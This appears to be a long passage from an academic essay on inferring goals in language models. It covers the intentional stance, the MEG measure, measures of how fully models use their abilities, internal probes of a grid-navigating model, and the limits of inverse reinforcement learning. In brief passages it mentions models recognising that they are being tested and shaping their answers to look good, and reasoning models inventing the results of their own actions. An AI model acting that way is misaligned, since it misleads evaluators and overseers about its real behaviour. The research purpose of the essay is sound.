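The pattern reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and working out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. A person playing chess against a computer uses it when she expects the computer to protect its queen, since she can't calculate what its circuits will do. On this reading, a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal helps predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and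 Søgaard, 2025) points out that several interpretations of a system's behaviour can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

On the inner-state reading, a goal is a state inside the system that helps cause its choices. Dietrich and List defend this view of human preferences, which they call mentalism. They hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which nobody can observe directly either. In their example, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes there is coffee at Starbucks but none in his office. If he learned the office had a coffee machine, the same preference would lead to a different action. The philosopher Daniel Hausman likewise argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences.

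Dietrich and List treat preferences and beliefs as higher-level psychological states, and they reject attempts to replace them with brain processes in explaining decisions. Mentalists therefore don't have to locate a preference in particular brain cells. In a language model, the counterpart of a preference could be a pattern spread across much of the network.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed the character reading in a 2023 *Nature* article, *Role play with large language models*. A model trained on text by vast numbers of people can continue the words of many characters, and a chatbot plays one of them. The character may have goals even if the model has none, just as Macbeth wants the crown though the actor playing him doesn't.

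The best-known example from Shanahan and his co-authors is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object hasn't necessarily settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They therefore describe the model as maintaining many possible characters at once and ruling some out with each new line of conversation.

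Evidence from games is mixed on whether goals belong to the characters a model plays. Abels and colleagues changed a model's estimated weights by giving it a persona, which supports the idea. But for most models in Cook and colleagues' study, detailed personas changed the explanations much more than the offers, so something other than the named character seems to have determined the offers. The distinction between the model's goals and the character's also matters less if developers train a model to play the same helpful assistant in every conversation, because the assistant's goals would then predict the model's behaviour as well as any goals of the model's own would. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a chatbot playing a dangerous character could do real harm.

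### From choices to a goal in four premises

An argument that starts from a model's choices and ends with a goal can use up to four premises:

- **Consistency:** the choices fit some utility function.
- **Prediction:** the function predicts the choices better than rival descriptions do.
- **Transfer:** it keeps doing so in new settings.
- **Production:** something in the model that corresponds to the function produces the choices.

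The readings differ in which of these they need.

| Reading | Consistency | Prediction | Transfer | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Needed | Not needed | Needed only for claims about new settings | Not needed |
| Pattern | Needed roughly | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Inner state | Useful evidence | Useful evidence | Useful evidence | Needed |
| Character | Needed within a role | Needed within a role | Needed within a role | The model must produce the role but need not share its goal |

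On the inner-state reading, a model can have a goal without choosing consistently, because other goals can outweigh it. Someone who wants to save money may still spend it half the time. But choices are often the only evidence of a goal, so in practice mentalists rely on the other premises too.

Consistency is easy to achieve. A model that always answers "50" satisfies GARP, and even a model that always picks the first option chooses consistently if an option's position in the list counts as part of the outcome. A supporter of the summary reading can accept this, but would then be using the same word for habits and goals.

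Dietrich and List object to the summary reading itself. They argue that no science has a fixed stock of evidence, because better instruments keep making new things observable, and that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure. The case for using evidence beyond choices is even stronger for language models with public weights, since researchers can record all of their internal activity.

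How well a goal predicts a model's choices depends on what it is compared with. Predicting better than random choice is easy, so the goal should be compared with the best description that mentions no goal, such as "answers half" or "repeats what people usually do in this game".

Transfer to a new setting can fail because the model has a good reason to choose differently there, and it can succeed merely because the instructions stay the same. The result also depends on the type of new setting. The fitted utilities predicted further choices but had no reliable effect when used as incentives.

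Production is the hardest premise to test because every choice, even a habitual one, has some cause inside the model. Researchers changed the offers by altering internal activity with control vectors, but finding activity that affects the offers isn't enough to show that a goal produced them. To work as a goal, the inner state has to combine with information about what each action would bring about.

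Psychologists use a similar idea to tell goals from habits. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes habits as relatively insensitive to the value of an outcome, whereas goal-directed behaviour involves selecting actions for their outcomes. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it is acting from habit. Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game with paid refusals was a test of this kind, and only R1-Distill fully adjusted to the new payoffs.

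### Four simple systems

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Everything the thermostat does fits a utility function that falls as the temperature moves away from 20°C, so the thermostat has a goal on the summary reading. The function also predicts what will happen when someone opens a window. But a description of the mechanism predicts this just as well and is at least as short, so anyone who knows how a thermostat works gains little by saying it has a goal. Dennett was still willing to count thermostats as very simple systems with beliefs and goals.

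The thermostat fits the inner-state reading of "goal" well. Its set point is a state inside the device that helps cause the switching, and turning the dial to 22°C changes the behaviour as one would predict. A mentalist can still deny that the set point is a goal, because nothing in the thermostat represents what heating does. If someone wired the switch backwards, the thermostat would keep heating a room that was already too warm.

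A lookup table could store an answer for every menu of three allocations, copied from a player who always picks the one with the highest total. On the summary and pattern readings, the table has the goal of maximising the total if the player does, because their choices are identical. On the inner-state reading, the table doesn't have that goal, because nothing in it represents a total, and changing one answer leaves the rest as they were. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine, with a stored reply for every possible stretch of conversation, to argue that the right behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

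Such a table would be impractically large. If every payoff is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are about a trillion menus of three allocations for two players. A model that picks the highest total on menus a researcher has just generated at random can't be recalling a stored answer for each one. Transfer can therefore give indirect evidence about how a model chooses, but it doesn't prove that the model adds up payoffs. A model that looked for the largest single number would also choose (4, 10) over (6, 6) and (9, 1). Offering it (8, 8) and (10, 1) would reveal the difference, because it would choose (10, 1), while a model that added up payoffs would choose (8, 8).

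In the dictator game, language models seem to come closer to following a fixed rule of splitting evenly. Suppose a model always gives away $50 of $100. In the plain game, a dislike of unequal payoffs and the rule "give half" both predict this. If each dollar given becomes $4 for the recipient, payoffs are equal when the model gives $20. If each becomes 25 cents, they are equal when it gives $80. A model that gives $50 every time is following the rule, and on the pattern reading it doesn't have equal payoffs as a goal. On the summary reading, a utility function still describes its choices, because giving half maximises the product of the payoffs in all three games. On the character reading, the model may be playing a person who splits things evenly out of politeness.

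In the last case, the user tells the model to maximise the total payoff, and it does. While the instruction stands, the goal of maximising the total predicts its choices, even in new games. A researcher can test whether obedience is a better description by telling the model to maximise its own payoff instead. If it obeys again, "does what the user asks" predicts both sets of choices, while "maximises the total" predicts only the first. A mentalist might say that the prompt created a temporary inner goal, much as an employee takes on a task from an employer. On the character reading, the goal belongs to the obedient assistant that the model is playing.

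### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better a candidate utility function predicts a system's actions than a uniformly random guess does.

The researcher first chooses which decisions to study and which outcomes the goal might concern. The next step is to predict how players with this utility function would act, from the clumsiest to the most skilled. For each average utility that a player could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, in order to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, the result is the logit rule, with a different precision λ for each level of skill. The formula is then

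MEG = max over λ of the average of [log P_λ(action) − log(1/n)].

Here P_λ(action) is the probability that the logit rule assigns to the action in that situation, n is the number of possible actions, and the logarithms are natural. The average is over the situations and actions that actually occur. If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms, and the utilities in the logit rule take later decisions into account.

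In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It smells which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The logit rule predicts the mouse best at λ = log 2, where it also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

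These scores measure the evidence that a mouse seeks cheese. The first mouse's first ten moves would typically be about 7 times as likely if it were seeking cheese as if it were walking at random. For the mouse that never misses, they would be 1,024 times as likely.

The same calculation works for choices in games. Suppose the first option has the higher total payoff in half of a set of menus and the second has it in the other half. A model that always picks the first option scores 0 for pursuing the total and 0.69 for choosing by position. Now suppose that in every menu one option has the higher total payoff and the other has the higher payoff for the model, and that half of the prompts tell the model to maximise the total and half tell it to maximise its own payoff. A model that obeys also scores 0 for pursuing the total. It scores 0.69 only if the utility function can depend on the instruction,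 which is why MacDermott and colleagues say that the outcomes considered must include the instruction when a system follows orders.

Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because the best-fitting precision, λ, halves. MEG is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. Because λ can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. To tell the two apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the score for systems that do worse than chance.

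They also prove that if a system's actions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. Suppose a model's choices affect a user's satisfaction only through the points scored in a game. A model that seeks the user's satisfaction will then be at least as goal-directed towards points, so high goal-directedness towards points doesn't show that the model ultimately seeks them.

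If the researcher has no specific goal in mind, MEG can be defined as the highest score among the utility functions in a given class. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. Scores fell as they made the agent's actions more random.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each side of the corner and tested an agent that acted optimally. Its score for the true goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its movements better. The pattern reading can therefore ascribe a narrower goal to an agent than the one its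 behaviour was optimal for.

A model's measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcomes the goal is defined over. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, provided that the class of utility functions is broad enough. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Measuring it towards payoffs in a dictator game with a fixed pot has the same problem, because each answer corresponds to exactly one set of payoffs. A model that always gives $50 of $100 would get the highest possible score, log 101 = 4.6, even if it were repeating a stock reply. Its score can fall only in games where the same answer leads to different payoffs.

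MEG also compares a goal with random behaviour rather than with a habit, so a high score supports only part of the prediction premise. Scores depend on the situations in which the system acts, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early action leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour when the situation changes might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, but they leave this for later work.

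### How fully a model uses its abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low MEG score even if it did everything it could to find the cheese. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal that it was given. With R for the average result on a task, their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual R − random R) / (R with full use of abilities − random R).

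Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of five blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17.4 cm if it used its abilities fully. If its towers average 16.8 cm, its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and the models could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues then simulated a player that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Three other tasks used the same method. The models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, or do this without knowing the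 heights in advance.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

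Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability. All eight models tested are now old. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason before answering because these often invented the results of their own actions.

The method assumes that models use their full abilities on the small tests. A model that was equally careless on the small tests and the large task would look less able than it is and could receive a perfect score. A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring early might be pursuing that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt.

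The measure applies naturally to a model that has been told to maximise the total payoff, because the researcher knows the goal. It is less useful for a model without that instruction. Everitt and colleagues say that they didn't measure goals that come from training.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG are technical. For example, if there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, and they say that wandering at random can't be distinguished from searching for cheese. This objection is weak because MEG is zero for every behaviour in that case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They also accept that technical problems like this would be easy to fix.

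Their more serious objection is that there is no general way to tell from behaviour how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese right now. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Similarly, a model that chooses the highest total payoff might have the goal of a high total in this game, in any game, or only when the payoffs are in dollars.

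They also point out that MEG treats the surroundings as something that doesn't respond strategically. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This problem would affect most of the games in which language models play each other. Researchers can avoid it by using a partner that follows a known rule, as Abels and colleagues did.

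Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in very different ways. Some systems may not store a goal at all. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which the brains of mice tracked progress through the structure of a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

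One study tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. It trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial. Even if goals can't be read from raw weights, they might be readable from a large model's activity while it works on a task.

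Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the framework that the researcher uses to model it. That seems right, and MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But dependence on a framework doesn't make the result arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen total payoff and list position as the candidate goals, the model that always picks the first option scores 0 for total payoff and 0.69 for list position, whoever does the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does count against claims to have found a model's one true goal. It is a much bigger problem for the inner-state reading than for Dennett, who never required that there be only one.

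### Behaviour and internal maps in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with a study of a model's internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids had between 7 and 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model tried each one ten times.

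The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this if the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

Other grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it collected the key in 67% of attempts and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. The prompt gave the key no value in these cases. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys are useful in games. On the pattern reading, "heads for the goal and is drawn to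 keys" describes the model better than the instructed goal alone.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity just before it began to reason. The best probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but was less reliable about walls. From each decoded map, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves and compared them with the model's actual moves:

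| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistaken actions would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is the same distinction as the one between Franz's beliefs and his preference for coffee.

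The evidence is suggestive, but some of these matches would occur by chance, because in open areas two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. The match improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

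Probes could also recover some of the model's upcoming moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from activity before it. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting the next five moves together, but the probe still got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but routes through a grid often repeat the same move, so guesses that took this into account would do better.

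None of this shows that the model uses the map or the plan to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the text positions the probes had read, did not change the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing that much activity is almost like giving the model a different prompt, so the production premise remains unproven even in a task where researchers knew the goal in advance.

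## Why different goals can produce the same choices

Suppose a model gives away half of $100 in 14 of 20 draws. Its true rate of equal splits could be between about 46% and 88%, and 2,000 draws would narrow that range to a width of about four percentage points. But we could not tell from any number of draws whether the model dislikes unequal payoffs or follows a rule of giving half, because either could produce the same choices.

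### Harmless differences and differences that a new game can reveal

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They watch an agent move between states, such as squares on a grid, and look for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward function gives each state a number of points, and the agent tries to collect as many as possible, usually counting later points for less.

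Some reward functions differ only in their units. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that, in their setting, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same number to each never changes which behaviour is best. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore acts like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It doesn't matter if we can't tell these two agents apart, just as it doesn't matter whether we measure payoffs in dollars or cents.

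Other changes to a player's values leave its choices the same only in some games. Suppose a player values three outcomes at 0, 6 and 10. Squaring these values gives 0, 36 and 100, which doesn't change the ranking or any choice between certain outcomes. But a player who maximises average value would choose the middle outcome, worth 6, over a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 5 on average. With the squared values, the same player would choose the coin toss, because it is worth 50 on average and the middle outcome is worth 36.

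Two functions can therefore predict the same choices in every game an experimenter has tried but different choices in the next. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. There may be a reward only at x, or there may also be a smaller one at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever that adds no steps. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent stays where it arrives, doesn't pass y on the way to x and discounts each step by a factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

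### A reward of zero fits any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the agent collects if it starts in state s and behaves as observed. The behaviour is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative action a,

average V of the next state after the observed action ≥ average V of the next state after a.

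If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every possible behaviour satisfies. A dictator who cares about nothing may keep the whole pot, split it or give it away, since all three are equally good. As Amin and Singh point out, more experiments never rule out this explanation, because an agent with no reward can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that has one.

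Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't show which reward function the agent has. If the only observation is a single gift of $50, this rule with a small penalty on large rewards would select a function that rewards only giving $50, which just restates the choice.

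Random utility models treat the zero utility function differently. Under the logit rule, a player who values all outcomes equally chooses each equally often, so a language model that gives $50 in 95% of draws can't have a utility of zero everywhere. This conclusion depends on the assumption about how the player makes errors as well as on the choices.

### One choice, three combinations of goal and planner

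*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. It treats the agent's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and includes the agent's skills and biases.

Suppose a player in a dictator game gives away $50 of $100, and the reward R is the negative of the gap between the two players' payoffs. The table shows the reward for three possible offers under R, under −R, and under a reward that is always zero.

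| Reward function | Give $0 | Give $50 | Give $100 | Planner that leads to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: dislikes gaps | −100 | 0 | −100 | Picks the highest reward |
| −R: likes gaps | 100 | 0 | 100 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always gives half |

The first player wants equality and is good at achieving it, the second wants inequality but always fails to achieve it, and the third follows a rule and has no goal.

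The earlier game, in which each dollar given becomes $4, can exclude the rule "always give half". But a longer rule, "give $50 in the plain game and $20 when each dollar becomes $4", fits both games, and one can extend it to any further game. The first two players agree in every possible game, because picking the highest value of R is the same as picking the lowest value of −R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour.

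Both explanations predict the same next choice. They differ on how to help the player, which would welcome a more equal split under the first explanation and a less equal one under the second. They also differ on what the player would do if its planning changed. A player that wants inequality but always fails to produce it would start keeping or giving away everything if it stopped making its mistake.

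Such a reversal is less far-fetched for language models than for people. In the prisoner's dilemmas with penalties that Han and colleagues tested, a model that mistook the penalties for rewards would appear to have the opposite of its actual goal. Correcting the misreading would reverse its choices without changing its values.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the intended explanation

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

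The shortest explanation of a behaviour is the shortest program for a reward function and planner that together produce it. Running that planner on that reward function gives the behaviour, which a few more lines of code can repackage as a fixed rule with a reward of zero, or as a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for doing what the behaviour prescribes and 0 for anything else. These empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Similarly, turning a reward function and its planner into their opposites takes little more than two minus signs. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the intended explanation had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the repackaging steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

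They also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, experiments have shown that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and a full account would need to quantify this effect for chocolate and for wine. Views about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time.

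They acknowledge that this second step is a conjecture, which makes it weaker than the proofs. The shortest explanation of a complicated pattern of behaviour can still be very long. If the reasonable explanation were the shortest, the empty ones built from it would be slightly longer, and simplicity would favour the right answer. But it would favour R over −R only by the length of the minus signs, which is a weak basis for deciding whether a player loves or hates equality.

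### What modest assumptions restore, and what they cost

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, and that no observation of behaviour could supply them. They call these normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree.

The assumptions needed to tell goals apart can be quite weak. The logit rule depends only on the product of the precision λ and the utility u, so reversing the signs of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Requiring λ to be positive rules out the explanation that the player wants inequality but consistently chooses against it. This only assumes that the player gets what it wants more often than it would by choosing at random.

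Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer can infer an agent's reward from weak assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone still allows the reversed explanation, since an agent could minimise −R in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks and can use those to learn how it plans.

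Researchers simulated agents with human-like biases moving around a grid. Some saw only a few steps ahead, some underestimated the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards close by. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to infer the rewards from the behaviour. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost far more accuracy than this gained. Overall, an exact model that assumed a nearly rational agent did better, even when that assumption was slightly wrong.

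A stronger assumption about how someone plans can, if it is wrong, lead an observer to misjudge what that person values. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who blames a weakness for short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

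Errors can also help an observer infer a person's goals, if the observer knows what kind of error to expect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

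With language models, researchers can nearly satisfy the assumption that rewards are known by telling a model what to maximise. They can measure its mistakes on that task, then assume that it plans in the same way, and so makes similar mistakes, when it has no instructions. This assumption could fail if, for instance, an explicit goal makes the model calculate payoffs that it would otherwise ignore.

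### What an observer can learn by choosing the games

Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter could learn with complete freedom to design the agent's environment. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent a choice between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates each time. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

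The same method could separate explanations that the menu of (9, 1), (6, 6) and (4, 10) couldn't. A player who maximises the total, the product or the other player's payoff ranks (4, 10) first, (6, 6) second and (9, 1) last. A researcher could then offer the player a choice between (6, 6) for certain and a gamble that gives (4, 10) with probability p and (9, 1) otherwise.

| What the player values | (9, 1) | (6, 6) | (4, 10) | Takes the gamble if p is above |
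|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 12 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Other's payoff | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Product | 9 | 36 | 40 | 0.87 |

However, a player who cares about the total but dislikes risk might also hold out for 0.87. The method finds a number for each outcome, up to the choice of units, but doesn't show why the player gives it that number.

Because the experimenter can test many states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the difference between the lowest and highest rewards, about 21 environments are enough. An experimenter who can use only certain environments can choose the one that would exclude the most remaining reward functions. Amin and Singh simulated this with mazes of 100 squares, one worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. They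 tried many analyses that used a single maze, and even the best misjudged some square by more than 5 points. Choosing further mazes in this way proved effective. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later applied the same idea to learning from human experts, whose time is expensive.

The guarantee holds only if the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. Arghal and colleagues add that the agent must see everything relevant and generalise perfectly to new environments, and they think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. If the agent doesn't behave optimally, more experiments wouldn't help, because an agent that wants the opposite and always fails would make the same choices in all of Amin and Singh's environments as one that pursues the goal and always succeeds.

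Experimenters have unusual freedom with language models because they can easily write any payoffs and any gamble into a prompt. But the theorem applies only if one fixed function produces all the answers, and models' estimated weights have often changed with the wording or the type of game.

### Knowing the goal but not the picture of the world

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices under new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when such an observer can rule out at least one decision. They assume that the agent has a model of how the world works and chooses the best decision according to that model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the conditions the observer has seen.

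In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Within this group, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The system is then deployed among patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but nobody has seen what either treatment does to the other 60% of patients at the new level. If treatment 1 works for none of them and treatment 0 for all, the difference in success rates is

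0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

If it is the other way round, the difference is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. The system may believe the difference is anywhere in between, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the difference would be at least 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0.

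The range widens as the assumptions weaken:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs match the observed results | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| They may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of health, which applies in at least 90% of cases where the observed measure shows health | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Nothing connects its idea of health to the observed measure | −1 | 1 |

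The range is also −1 to 1 if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. In both of these last cases, past behaviour rules nothing out. Bellot and colleagues get narrower ranges when the observer has seen the agent in several environments or knows something about which causes affect which outcomes. The ranges describe the worst case, and many of the beliefs they allow would be strange for a competent system to hold.

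They prove a related result about fairness. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent believes that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. If people in the person's own group average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent could believe that they would have done, on average, anywhere from 0.7 worse to 0.3 better in the other group. Behaviour alone can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, because a difference of zero is always possible, nor can it show that the agent believes they are close to fair. Economic games avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter can swap the players' roles and see whether the choice changes.

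### Four rival explanations for a language model's choices

The arguments so far apply to any agent, but a language model's choice may also have explanations specific to language models that don't involve a goal about payoffs. The model may recall a published game, comply with what the user seems to want, imitate a human participant, or recognise that it is in a test.

The version of the dictator game in which each dollar given becomes $4 shows how these could come apart.

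| Source of the choice | Expected offer | What should change the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of equal payoffs | $20 | The exchange rate |
| Recall of the standard game | Probably $50 | How closely the prompt resembles the standard game |
| Compliance | Whatever the user seems to want | Hints about the user's wishes |
| Imitation | Whatever participants would give | The model's forecast of participants |
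| Recognition of a test | Whatever looks good in a test | Signs that someone is evaluating the model |

There is direct evidence that models recognise famous games. Cook and colleagues found references to known experiments in the models' written reasoning. They also cite Lorè and Heydari (2024), who observed that more advanced models often identified the type of game and recalled the theoretically correct strategy. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate recall from preference, and their disguised games can't do so because the disguises changed the question as well as the story.

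A better experiment would independently vary whether the story is familiar and whether the payoffs are standard or changed so that the published answer is wrong for the suspected goal. The story should affect choices more if the model is recalling the published answer, and the payoffs should matter more if it is pursuing a goal. Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, which paid players for refusing offers, covered the payoff half of this design. Qwen3-32B's choices there fit recall of the usual human threshold, but those of R1-Distill don't, because it adjusted to the new payoffs.

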